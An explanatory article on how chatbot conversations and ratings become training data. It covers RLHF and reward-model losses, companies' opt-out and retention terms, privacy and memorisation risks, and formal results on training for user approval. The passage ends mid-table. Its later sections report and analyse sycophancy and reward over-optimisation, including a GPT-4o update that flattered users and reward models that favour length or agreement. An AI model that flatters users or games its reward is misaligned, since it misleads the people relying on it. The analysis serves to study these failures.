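# How User Feedback in Deployed Chatbots Shapes Later Models

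## How conversations and ratings become training data

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The companies that run chatbots record what people type, which answers they rate and whether they come back, and use some of those records to build the next model.

The records are large because chatbots have so many users. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users as of 2 December 2026, according to *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), Mediasat's report on an OpenAI press briefing held that day. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), lists OpenAI's earlier figures, which rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025 and more than 1 billion at the end of August 2026. These are OpenAI's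 own counts. Fewer people contribute training data, because individuals can opt out and OpenAI excludes business customers' conversations from training by default.

### Logs first, training later

A language model's weights, the very large set of numbers it computes with, normally stay fixed while people talk to a deployed chatbot. If a user points out an arithmetic mistake, the model may well give the right answer on the next try, because the correction is now part of the text it works from. But another user who asks the same question a minute later gets an answer from the same weights, and quite possibly the same mistake. For the correction to reach other users, the company has to store the conversation, select it, train the model on it, and replace the old weights with the new ones.

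That cycle takes weeks or months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after the model launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. Each update involved a new round of training, and the average gap between them was about ten weeks.

Recommendation feeds can learn from user behavior much faster than chatbots do. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a newsletter post from shortly after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, contrasts the usual practice of training on usage data in batches with a system that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had described. In that system, a training program processes users' actions as they happen and regularly copies the updated weights to the servers that choose what people see next. Training in batches is slower, but it gives a chatbot developer time to filter the data and test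 the new model before releasing it.

Conversations are only part of the training data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources: the public internet, data from partner companies, and information that users, paid trainers and researchers provide. OpenAI does not give the proportions. *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets before using them.

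### From predicting words to earning rewards

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next word throughout an enormous body of text. OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's first guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but hasn't been specifically trained to answer questions.

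Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The procedure is much the same, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good answers, which the model learns to imitate. OpenAI uses both humans and existing models to write those answers.

Judging an answer is usually quicker than writing one, and this is where ratings become useful. A developer can collect judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. In the classic arrangement an annotator, a person paid to judge answers under written guidelines, sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Call the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

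$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, averaged over all the pairs. If both answers have the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the wrong answer leads by two points, the loss is 2.13, so training adjusts the reward model most on the pairs it gets badly wrong.

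Users of a live product seldom supply pairs. They see one answer and either react or don't. For data like this the developer trains a classifier that estimates $p$, the probability that an answer will get a reaction. With the label $t$ set to 1 for a reaction and 0 for none, the loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$-\big[\,t \log p + (1-t)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

The loss is close to zero when a confident prediction is right and large when it is wrong. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both losses in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained one reward model with the binary loss on heart reactions from users of Meta's chatbot, and another with the Bradley-Terry loss on annotators' comparisons.

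The choice of loss affects what the reward model learns. A pairwise loss subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels, which doesn't happen when the model is trained on single answers. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use them to close a conversation warmly. A classifier trained on single answers can therefore predict hearts partly by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give them. This does no harm when the developer only compares answers to the same prompt. It becomes a problem if the classifier also gives higher scores to the style of those conversations, so that a warm sign-off raises the score of an answer about tax.

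Once there is a reward model, reinforcement learning can begin. The chatbot model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy, receives a prompt and writes one or more answers. The reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the scores come from a model of human judgements, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form it maximises

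$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and the KL term measures how far the two sets of answer probabilities have drifted apart. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. A reward model is only reliable on answers that resemble those it saw in training, and the penalty keeps the policy in that neighbourhood.

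Commercial developers combine several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of model behaviour, and whether users like the answers, and says the relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. In rejection sampling, a simpler related method, the developer generates several answers, keeps the one with the highest score, and serves it or trains on it.

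### Five uses of usage data

The simplest way to use real conversations is as a source of prompts, which requires no ratings. They include half-finished questions, pasted error messages and odd requests that a hired writer would be unlikely to invent. Han and colleagues used prompts from live traffic for their training on hearts and for part of their training on helpfulness. In such a setup, the policy writes new answers to the old prompts and a reward model scores them, so the original user's opinion of the original answer need not be used.

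A developer can also train a model to imitate the chatbot's past answers. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", which could cover this use and several others. The developer needs to select which answers to use, because a model trained to copy all of them would copy the mistakes too. Ratings and users' corrections can help identify the answers worth copying.

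Ratings also serve as labels for training a reward model. A small number of ratings can have a wide effect because the reward model scores vast numbers of answers that no user has seen, and any pattern it learned from the ratings, good or bad, affects all of those scores. OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

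Finding failures, by contrast, can take very little data, and one well-described complaint may be enough. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An engineer who reads the conversation may find a bug, a missing skill or an unpleasant habit, and can then write new training examples or a new test. OpenAI considers real-world use especially valuable for detecting subtle changes in tone and style, which its prepared tests can miss.

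Finally, user reactions help decide which candidate model a company releases. After internal tests and safety checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which a small number of users get the new model. The company compares their thumbs ratings, choices between two side-by-side answers and patterns of use with those of people using the existing model. The test doesn't change the model's weights. But if a company repeatedly builds several candidates and keeps the one that users respond to best, its models will move towards what users respond to, even if no conversation enters a training set.

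Memory is separate from all five. Many chatbots can store notes about a person, such as a job, a dietary restriction or a preference for short answers, and add them to the text that the model works from in that person's later chats. This changes the chatbot's behavior for that user without changing the shared weights. OpenAI promises that chats in ChatGPT's Temporary Chat setting will neither create memories nor train models, which may be one reason people confuse memory with training. A user who finds that the chatbot "has learned" their taste is most likely seeing the effect of memory, which is no evidence that their ratings changed the model for anyone else.

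### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction that the developer infers from the user's behaviour or wording, such as rephrasing a question, complaining, carrying on or returning the next day. Papers use these terms differently. Han and colleagues call hearts implicit, although a user leaves one deliberately, by pressing and holding on a message.

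Users rarely give explicit feedback. On Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of the model's messages received a heart. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks and found thumbs ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (2026) found 65 clicks on the dislike button in a sample of 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, or 0.16%. The products and units of counting differ, but all three rates are below 1%.

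A short calculation shows what this means for training. Han and colleagues built a training set of 1 million examples in which 10% carried a heart, so it held 100,000 positive examples. At a rate of 0.1%, the number of messages needed to yield 100,000 separate hearts is

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.001} = 100{,}000{,}000$$

Collecting 100,000 ratings would take about 17 million messages at the Cider Chat rate for thumbs, or 100 million at a rate of one heart per 1,000 messages. A service with hundreds of millions of users can easily reach 100 million messages. A start-up with 10,000 users who each receive ten messages a day would collect about 100 hearts a day, so it would need 1,000 days to collect 100,000. Paid annotators rate every item they are given, so they need to see only 100,000 items to produce the same number of labels.

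Sparsity is also why Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts to 10%. In a random sample of a million messages, only about 1,000 would have a heart, so a classifier that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time. Raising the share inflates the predicted probabilities. If nothing else about the sample changes, a prediction of 10% corresponds to about 0.1% in live traffic. The ranking of answers stays the same, so the classifier can still be used to compare them.

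Rebalancing cannot fix the ambiguity of the zeros, though, because every message without a heart gets the same label. The message may have annoyed or bored the user, or solved their problem so well that they closed the app. The user may also never have found the button.

Implicit feedback fills part of this gap. In the same 40,000 sessions, *UXBench* detected 10,337 cases in which a user repeated a request and 4,773 in which they rephrased it, as well as 756 quick follow-ups that suggested skimming, 199 complaints and 187 dismissals. That is 250 implicit signs of dissatisfaction for every click on the dislike button, but these signs are far less certain than a click. The method counts a repeat or a rephrasing when a new message is worded much like the previous one, so it could count a satisfied user who pastes the same instruction above ten different paragraphs. And since *UXBench* derived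 its rules from the turns around explicit dislikes, the rules partly reflect how the few people who click behave.

The wording of follow-up messages is another source. *Reading Between the Lines* scored the sentiment of what developers typed after each answer, which works for any answer that gets a reply, and found that they expressed displeasure more readily than praise. In personalised feeds, by contrast, designers typically read implicit feedback as a sign of liking, according to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025). A chatbot maker that relied on follow-up messages alone would learn much more about failures than successes. Even the complaints are hard to learn from, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls such feedback useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

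*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* reports that people who use recommendation feeds now deliberately change what they click and watch to steer what they see next. Chatbot users have less reason to do this as long as their reactions take months to reach a model, but Han and colleagues still describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial".

### Users and annotators

Interconnects ranks paid judgements above everyday interaction in quality, but notes that everyday interaction is more plentiful. This is one researcher's judgement rather than a measurement. It seems right as a rule of thumb, but "quality" has two different meanings here.

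Annotators follow instructions, compare answers to the same prompt, and can take the time to check a claim if the guidelines ask for it. But they didn't write the prompt, don't have to send the email or run the code, and never find out whether the advice worked. Han and colleagues at Meta argue strongly that annotation captures preferences researchers have defined, and that annotators may not share the priorities of ordinary users. Meta has a commercial interest in learning from user feedback instead, but the gap between annotators and users is real.

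Users know what they wanted and sometimes learn whether they got it. But someone who asks a medical question because they don't know the answer will struggle to judge whether the reply is correct, and will tend to rate its clarity, tone, confidence and agreement with them instead. Refusals are the clearest example of this problem. Han and colleagues found that their heart-based reward model sometimes gave low scores to answers that rightly declined a request, since users rarely send hearts in response to refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they left the bias in place and used a separate reward model, trained on expert annotators' judgements of safety, to counteract it.

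## What developers disclose and what users have agreed to

OpenAI trained models on its customers' text before ChatGPT existed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions. Many of the training prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try out OpenAI's models. Those customers repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The team left out requests that customers' own software sent through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Those requests would often have contained text from the customers' own users, who never saw the notice.

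The customers supplied only prompts. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers to another 33,000, and these rankings trained the reward model. Both sets mixed customers' prompts with prompts the contractors wrote. A third set of 31,000, used for reinforcement learning, came entirely from customers. Ouyang and colleagues took no more than 200 prompts from any one user and filtered personal details out of the training prompts.

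They also found some evidence that realistic prompts matter. They trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, and had contractors judge the results on prompts from customers whose text was in none of the training data. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained only to imitate contractors' answers in 73% of comparisons. Against the same baseline, the T0 version won 27% and the FLAN version 30%. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to compose something, which may explain why training on the public collections worked poorly. But the baseline learned from contractors' answers as well as customers' prompts, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

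### Flagged mistakes in GPT-4

A year later OpenAI was drawing on users' judgements too. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company collected "real-world ChatGPT data that has been flagged by users as being not factual", along with additional labelled comparisons for training its reward models. This probably means that OpenAI used the flags to find the model's errors, and that paid labellers then produced the comparisons. The wording leaves open whether OpenAI also trained a reward model directly on the flagged answers.

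The flags were meant to reduce open-domain hallucinations, in which a model confidently makes false statements about the world. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding them. Part of that gain came from GPT-4 being a more capable model to begin with. For closed-domain hallucinations, such as a summary that contains things the original article didn't, the same report describes using GPT-4 to generate the training data by listing the errors in its own answers and rewriting the answers to remove them. The improvement there was 29 points. This shows that a developer can make large gains on factual errors without user flags, but not that synthetic data works better, because the two tests differ.

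OpenAI also used users' text to train GPT-4 when to refuse, taking most of the prompts from "production traffic (with consent from users)". That consent could range from agreeing to an explicit request to leaving a default setting unchanged.

### Defaults and opt-outs

By the autumn of 2025, it was the norm for large American developers to train on consumers' chats by default. For the Stanford study *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies train on these chats unless the user objects, and that some offer no clear way to object. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice inside its chatbot.

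They also assume that a company does whatever its policy says it "may" do, unless the company rules the practice out. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type, but it is weaker as evidence of what companies do, because a company can reserve a right it seldom uses.

The table lists the terms for ordinary accounts. OpenAI's terms come from its *Data controls in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, and from its retention rules. Anthropic's come from its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The entries for Google and Meta are older and describe the terms as of May 2025.

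| Company and chatbot | Trains on consumer chats by default | How to stop it | How long chats are kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Claude | Yes, unless the user declines | Privacy settings, or an incognito chat | Five years if the user allows training, 30 days otherwise | Anthropic |
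| Google, Gemini | Yes | Unclear | 18 months, adjustable to 3 or 36; three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | King and colleagues |
| Meta, Meta AI | Yes | No clear route | As long as Meta considers necessary | King and colleagues |

It is unclear whether Google offered an opt-out, because King and colleagues contradict themselves. They write that neither Google nor Meta offered a clear way to opt out, but their summary table lists an opt-out for Google. They also report that Gemini had temporary chats, which Google kept for three days and didn't train on. Meta also trained on posts, photos and captions from its other products, but not on private messages.

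ChatGPT users can opt out of training in a few taps, but the setting applies only to new conversations. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a separate setting for the files and other context around a task, and voice mode has its own control. People who use ChatGPT without an account have to make the choice in each browser. In Daybreak, a program that gives approved users access for more sensitive work, OpenAI may train on sessions even when users have opted out. OpenAI says this helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

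By default, OpenAI also excludes data from education and healthcare workspaces and the API from training, as it does business customers' data. Organisations can still choose to share feedback, evaluation data or API inputs and outputs through their settings. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which businesses have privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it. The system also limits what later models can learn from. For example, a law student's practice contract on a free account may enter the training data, but a law firm's contract review on a business account is excluded by default.

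Rules for teenagers differ more. In May 2025 Anthropic didn't accept users under 18, Microsoft accepted them but didn't train on their chats, and Google trained on their chats only if they opted in. King and colleagues inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably trained on teenagers' chats by default, because those companies accepted users as young as 13 and didn't say they treated them differently. OpenAI now lets a parent or guardian manage the training setting on a linked teen account.

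### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic was the exception until 2025. An earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on chats unless the user had opted in or reported the material, or the company had flagged the conversation for a safety review. In August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to choose a setting. After that date they had to choose one before they could continue using Claude.

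Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online services' terms, classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy permits training unless the user disables it. King and colleagues read it the same way. Both descriptions have some merit. Asking users to choose is better than leaving the setting in a menu, but under the old policy a user who did nothing kept their chats out of training.

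Anthropic also extended how long it keeps data from users who allow training, from 30 days to five years. The new terms apply to new chats and to old ones that users resume. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training, but deleting a conversation doesn't change models already trained on it.

### What a rating permits

Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, a thumbs-down gives the company permission to use the conversation, though most people would probably take it to mean "this answer was bad". OpenAI says that if someone who has opted out of training rates an answer, it may train on the entire conversation. A person could spend forty messages on the details of a divorce, rate only the last answer because it got a filing deadline wrong, and thereby allow OpenAI to train on all forty messages.

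Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* similarly lists submitted feedback as grounds for training in its own right, alongside the user's general permission and safety flags. When someone clicks a thumbs button, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. This does not remove any name the user typed in the conversation. For paying organisations, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes commercial products from training by default, except for chats that someone has reported through the thumbs button.

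King and colleagues found that only Google and Anthropic explicitly stated in their documents that they train models on user feedback, though OpenAI now does so on its help page. OpenAI may use rated conversations even from people who have otherwise opted out of training, so ratings can come from a wider group of users than the ordinary chats it trains on. But people who opted out for privacy and know this rule have a good reason never to rate anything, which would remove some of the most cautious users from the feedback.

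### Agreement in the legal sense

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, allows companies to process personal data on several grounds, including consent. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) bases training on "legitimate interests" instead of consent, citing its own interests and those of third parties and broader society. King and colleagues found the same basis in the policies of every company in their sample that cited the GDPR. A European user who has never opened OpenAI's settings page therefore hasn't consented to training in the legal sense, but does have a right to object.

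King and colleagues summarise the legitimate interest rule as covering processing that a business activity requires, so long as it doesn't seriously affect people's rights and freedoms. Their example of a company that failed this test is Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from people's faces without asking them. European authorities prohibited it from doing business in the EU. Chatbot developers are in a stronger position because their users know they are using the service and can usually find an opt-out setting. Their position is closer to Clearview's when users write about other people, such as an ex-husband or a colleague, who have no account, no opt-out setting and probably no idea that the conversation took place.

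The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which King and colleagues call the country's most comprehensive, gives residents rights to see, correct and delete their data, to limit the use of sensitive information, to stop its sale or sharing, and to equal treatment when they exercise those rights. None of these is a general right to refuse the use of their data for model training. King and colleagues count three cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies delete algorithms as well as the personal data behind them, though none involved a large language model developer.

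Courts can also override a company's promises about deletion. In 2025, during the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep consumer chats that it would normally have deleted within 30 days. For several months, chats that users deleted disappeared from their screens but stayed in OpenAI's storage. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), that obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still holds some data from the preceding months under restricted access. OpenAI describes the order as an overreach. The order didn't give it permission to train on the retained chats.

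### What a model can remember

Training a model on conversations adds a privacy risk beyond that of storing them. The model may memorise a passage and repeat it to anyone who types the right prompt, whereas an intruder has to break into a server to read stored chats. King and colleagues cite research in which models reproduced personal data from their training text, either by accident or under deliberate attack.

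Models memorise some text because they are trained to predict it. A model can complete "The capital of France is" using a fact that appears in thousands of documents, but no general pattern predicts the digits after "My account number is", so the model can only do better on that sentence by storing them. One example among billions may have little effect, but if a user pastes the same letter into fifty conversations, training pushes the weights towards those digits fifty times. Removing duplicates therefore reduces the risk, and so should a cap on prompts per user like the one Ouyang and colleagues used.

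The risk also depends on how the developer uses the conversation. It is most direct when a model is trained to reproduce the text. A reward model trained on the same conversation outputs only a score, so it has no obvious way to reveal a user's address. Reinforcement learning on users' prompts falls in between, because it trains the chatbot on its own new answers, which may repeat details from the prompt. A policy that lets the company "train our models" allows all three uses.

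Filtering works best on details that follow a pattern, such as email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers, which software can find and replace before training. Microsoft gave the most specific account of its filtering in the documents that King and colleagues read. It says it removes details including names, phone numbers, device identifiers and addresses, and blurs faces in images. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, but neither company gives an error rate.

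Context is harder to remove than names and numbers. A message from "the only vet on the island" about her own drinking contains neither, but her neighbours would recognise her at once. A filter that caught this would have to remove the job, the place or the problem, and would probably remove much of what made the conversation useful for training. Developers can also train a chatbot not to reveal personal information, as Anthropic says it does, but King and colleagues note that attackers have repeatedly got past such safeguards. In their view, nobody can practically isolate the effect of a single piece of training data, which makes the risk to any one user hard to estimate, though research suggests it isn't zero.

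After a user deletes a chat, a de-identified copy can remain in a training set. In its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties, and content it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account for training. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* repeats the exception for de-identified content.

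### The missing numbers

All these documents describe what a company may do with a user's conversation, but include almost nothing about what it does with a typical one. OpenAI published the sizes of InstructGPT's three datasets, but when it described how it reduced GPT-4's hallucinations, it didn't give the number of flagged conversations. The consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how many chats enter a training run, what share of users opt out, or how many conversations become available for training only because someone rated an answer.

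OpenAI doesn't publish the weight it gives to user reactions. Its privacy policy would read the same whether a thumbs-up counted for a tenth of the total reward or a thousandth. Even someone who knew the exact weight couldn't predict its effect from that alone, because a small reward can have a large effect if it is the only one that favours a particular habit, such as praising the user's ideas.

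To measure how user data affects a release, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical versions of a model, one with the data and one without, and compare them. OpenAI instead published a comparison of GPT-4's factual accuracy with GPT-3.5's, but the base model, the labelled comparisons and the user-flagged data had all changed between the two.

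## What theory predicts when user approval is the target

The standard mathematics of RLHF shows how a reward based on user reactions could undo what a model learned from an older reward. A user's approval is usually good evidence that an answer helped. But according to several formal arguments, training on approval can lead a chatbot to give answers that users approve of but that don't help them. Each argument rests on assumptions that fit some chatbots better than others.

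### How a new reward can outweigh an old safeguard

If RLHF reached its exact optimum with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / $\beta$):

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, derives the formula. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so $r - \beta(\log(\pi/\pi_0) + 1)$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula, which is much older than chatbots. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

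With only two answers, $Z$ cancels and the odds get multiplied by exp(reward gap / $\beta$). Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and the chatbot can flatter the user or point out the flaw. The numbers below are invented and assume $\beta$ = 0.5.

| Rewards in use | Flattering answer's reward minus frank answer's | Odds multiplied by | Probability of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
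| None (starting model) | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Primary reward | −1 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| Primary reward plus user signal | +0.5 | 2.72 | 23% |

The primary reward scores the frank answer 1 point higher than the flattering one, and nearly eliminates flattery. The developer then adds a user signal that scores flattery 1 point higher and gives it a weight of 1.5, so the net gap is −1 + 1.5 = +0.5 in favour of flattery. Flattery is now more than twice as common as it was before any training, even though the primary reward is unchanged. If the primary reward had scored the two answers equally, a user signal with a weight of only 0.5 would have had the same effect.

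The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it penalizes how far the probabilities move, regardless of direction. A smaller $\beta$ allows more flattery. At 0.25, the same net gap raises it to 45%. Real training only approximates the formula, and a real chatbot has far more than two possible answers, so the example can't predict how much flattery a given weight would produce in a product.

### When preference training increases sycophancy

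In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the general condition under which training increases agreement with a user's false belief. They divided the possible answers to a prompt into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Under the formula above, training increases agreement on that prompt exactly when the average of exp(reward / $\beta$) is higher among the endorsing answers than among the correcting ones.

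The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If the model flatters users only 0.1% of the time before training, the net gap of +0.5 in the business-plan example raises that rate to just 0.27%. A model that already corrects mistakes reliably before training is therefore much safer than one that does so inconsistently.

Because the condition involves an exponential, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every frank answer scores 0, while 95% of flattering answers score −1 and the other 5% are charming enough to score +3. The average flattering answer then scores −0.8. With $\beta$ at 5, training reduces flattery from 10% to about 9%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it increases flattery to 69%, nearly all of it the charming kind. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would wrongly expect flattery to fall at the lower $\beta$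 too.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias back to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences well, the bias depends on the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, which can differ from a simple majority. If people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, agreement wins nine pairs out of ten, but the average log-odds still favours correction. A few errors that nearly everybody rejects can therefore keep the reward model from favouring agreement, even when people mildly prefer it in most pairs.

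Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding cues such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they then used rejection sampling with $N$ answers per prompt, agreement became more common as $N$ grew on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment used quiz-style questions and deliberately biased prompts, so it doesn't measure how often rewards favour agreement in ordinary conversations.

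*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy because people's preferences are too rich for pairwise choices to capture. The results from Shapira and colleagues count against this claim, since reward models built from preference data favoured correction on most of the prompts they tested. The argument in *Via Negativa* gives a reason to expect some bias to survive, but it doesn't prove that the bias must outweigh the preference for correction.

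Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone whose prompt contains a misconception usually believes it and is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it, while an independent annotator may not share the misconception. The researchers didn't test this conjecture, but if it is right, it applies directly to thumbs and hearts, which come from the people who wrote the prompts.

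### Pushing a reward model too far

Even if users judged every answer perfectly, a reward model trained on their judgements would make mistakes. Optimisation makes these mistakes more important, because the answers that the reward model overrates are among those it scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models while tracking the gold model's scores for the chatbot's answers.

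The small model's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The first curve is for best-of-$n$ sampling (also called rejection sampling), and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ describe the early gain and the later loss. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The team chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

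Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may reward length itself, and the chatbot will keep adding paragraphs after they stop helping. Meta's researchers later saw a similar shortcut in live tests of a chatbot trained on heart reactions.

Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. In this setup, the KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training early, since it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model should help more. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant, splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds of this process adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score. A company that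 regularly gathers new ratings could benefit from this, but the team didn't test the prediction.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls too slowly as its size grows. In that case, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty can work.

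The latest of these studies puts a limit on what more data can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, showed that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Allowing more divergence than about $\log M$ invites over-optimisation. In the simplest version of their model, where every answer is a candidate for every prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the upper limit on the gain by only about 40%. They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model, and it fitted well.

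Gao's team and Aouad's team both treat the judge's preferences as the truth. Gao's team calls this their main limitation, since people may choose answers that only appear to give them what they want. A developer with unlimited ratings could model user approval perfectly, but the model would include any bias towards flattery in those ratings.

### When people use more than they want

Engagement has a different problem, which is that people often do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps or hopes somebody will take the bowl away.

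In their model, a user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. An impulsive self, "system 1", takes the next item automatically with probability $p$, which they call the content's moreishness. A reflective self, "system 2", gets an average value $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

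$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as the benefit isn't negative. If it would be, the reflective self never opens the app. In the following invented example, $q$ = 0.75, $v$ = 2 and $W$ = 1, so only the moreishness changes.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
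| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
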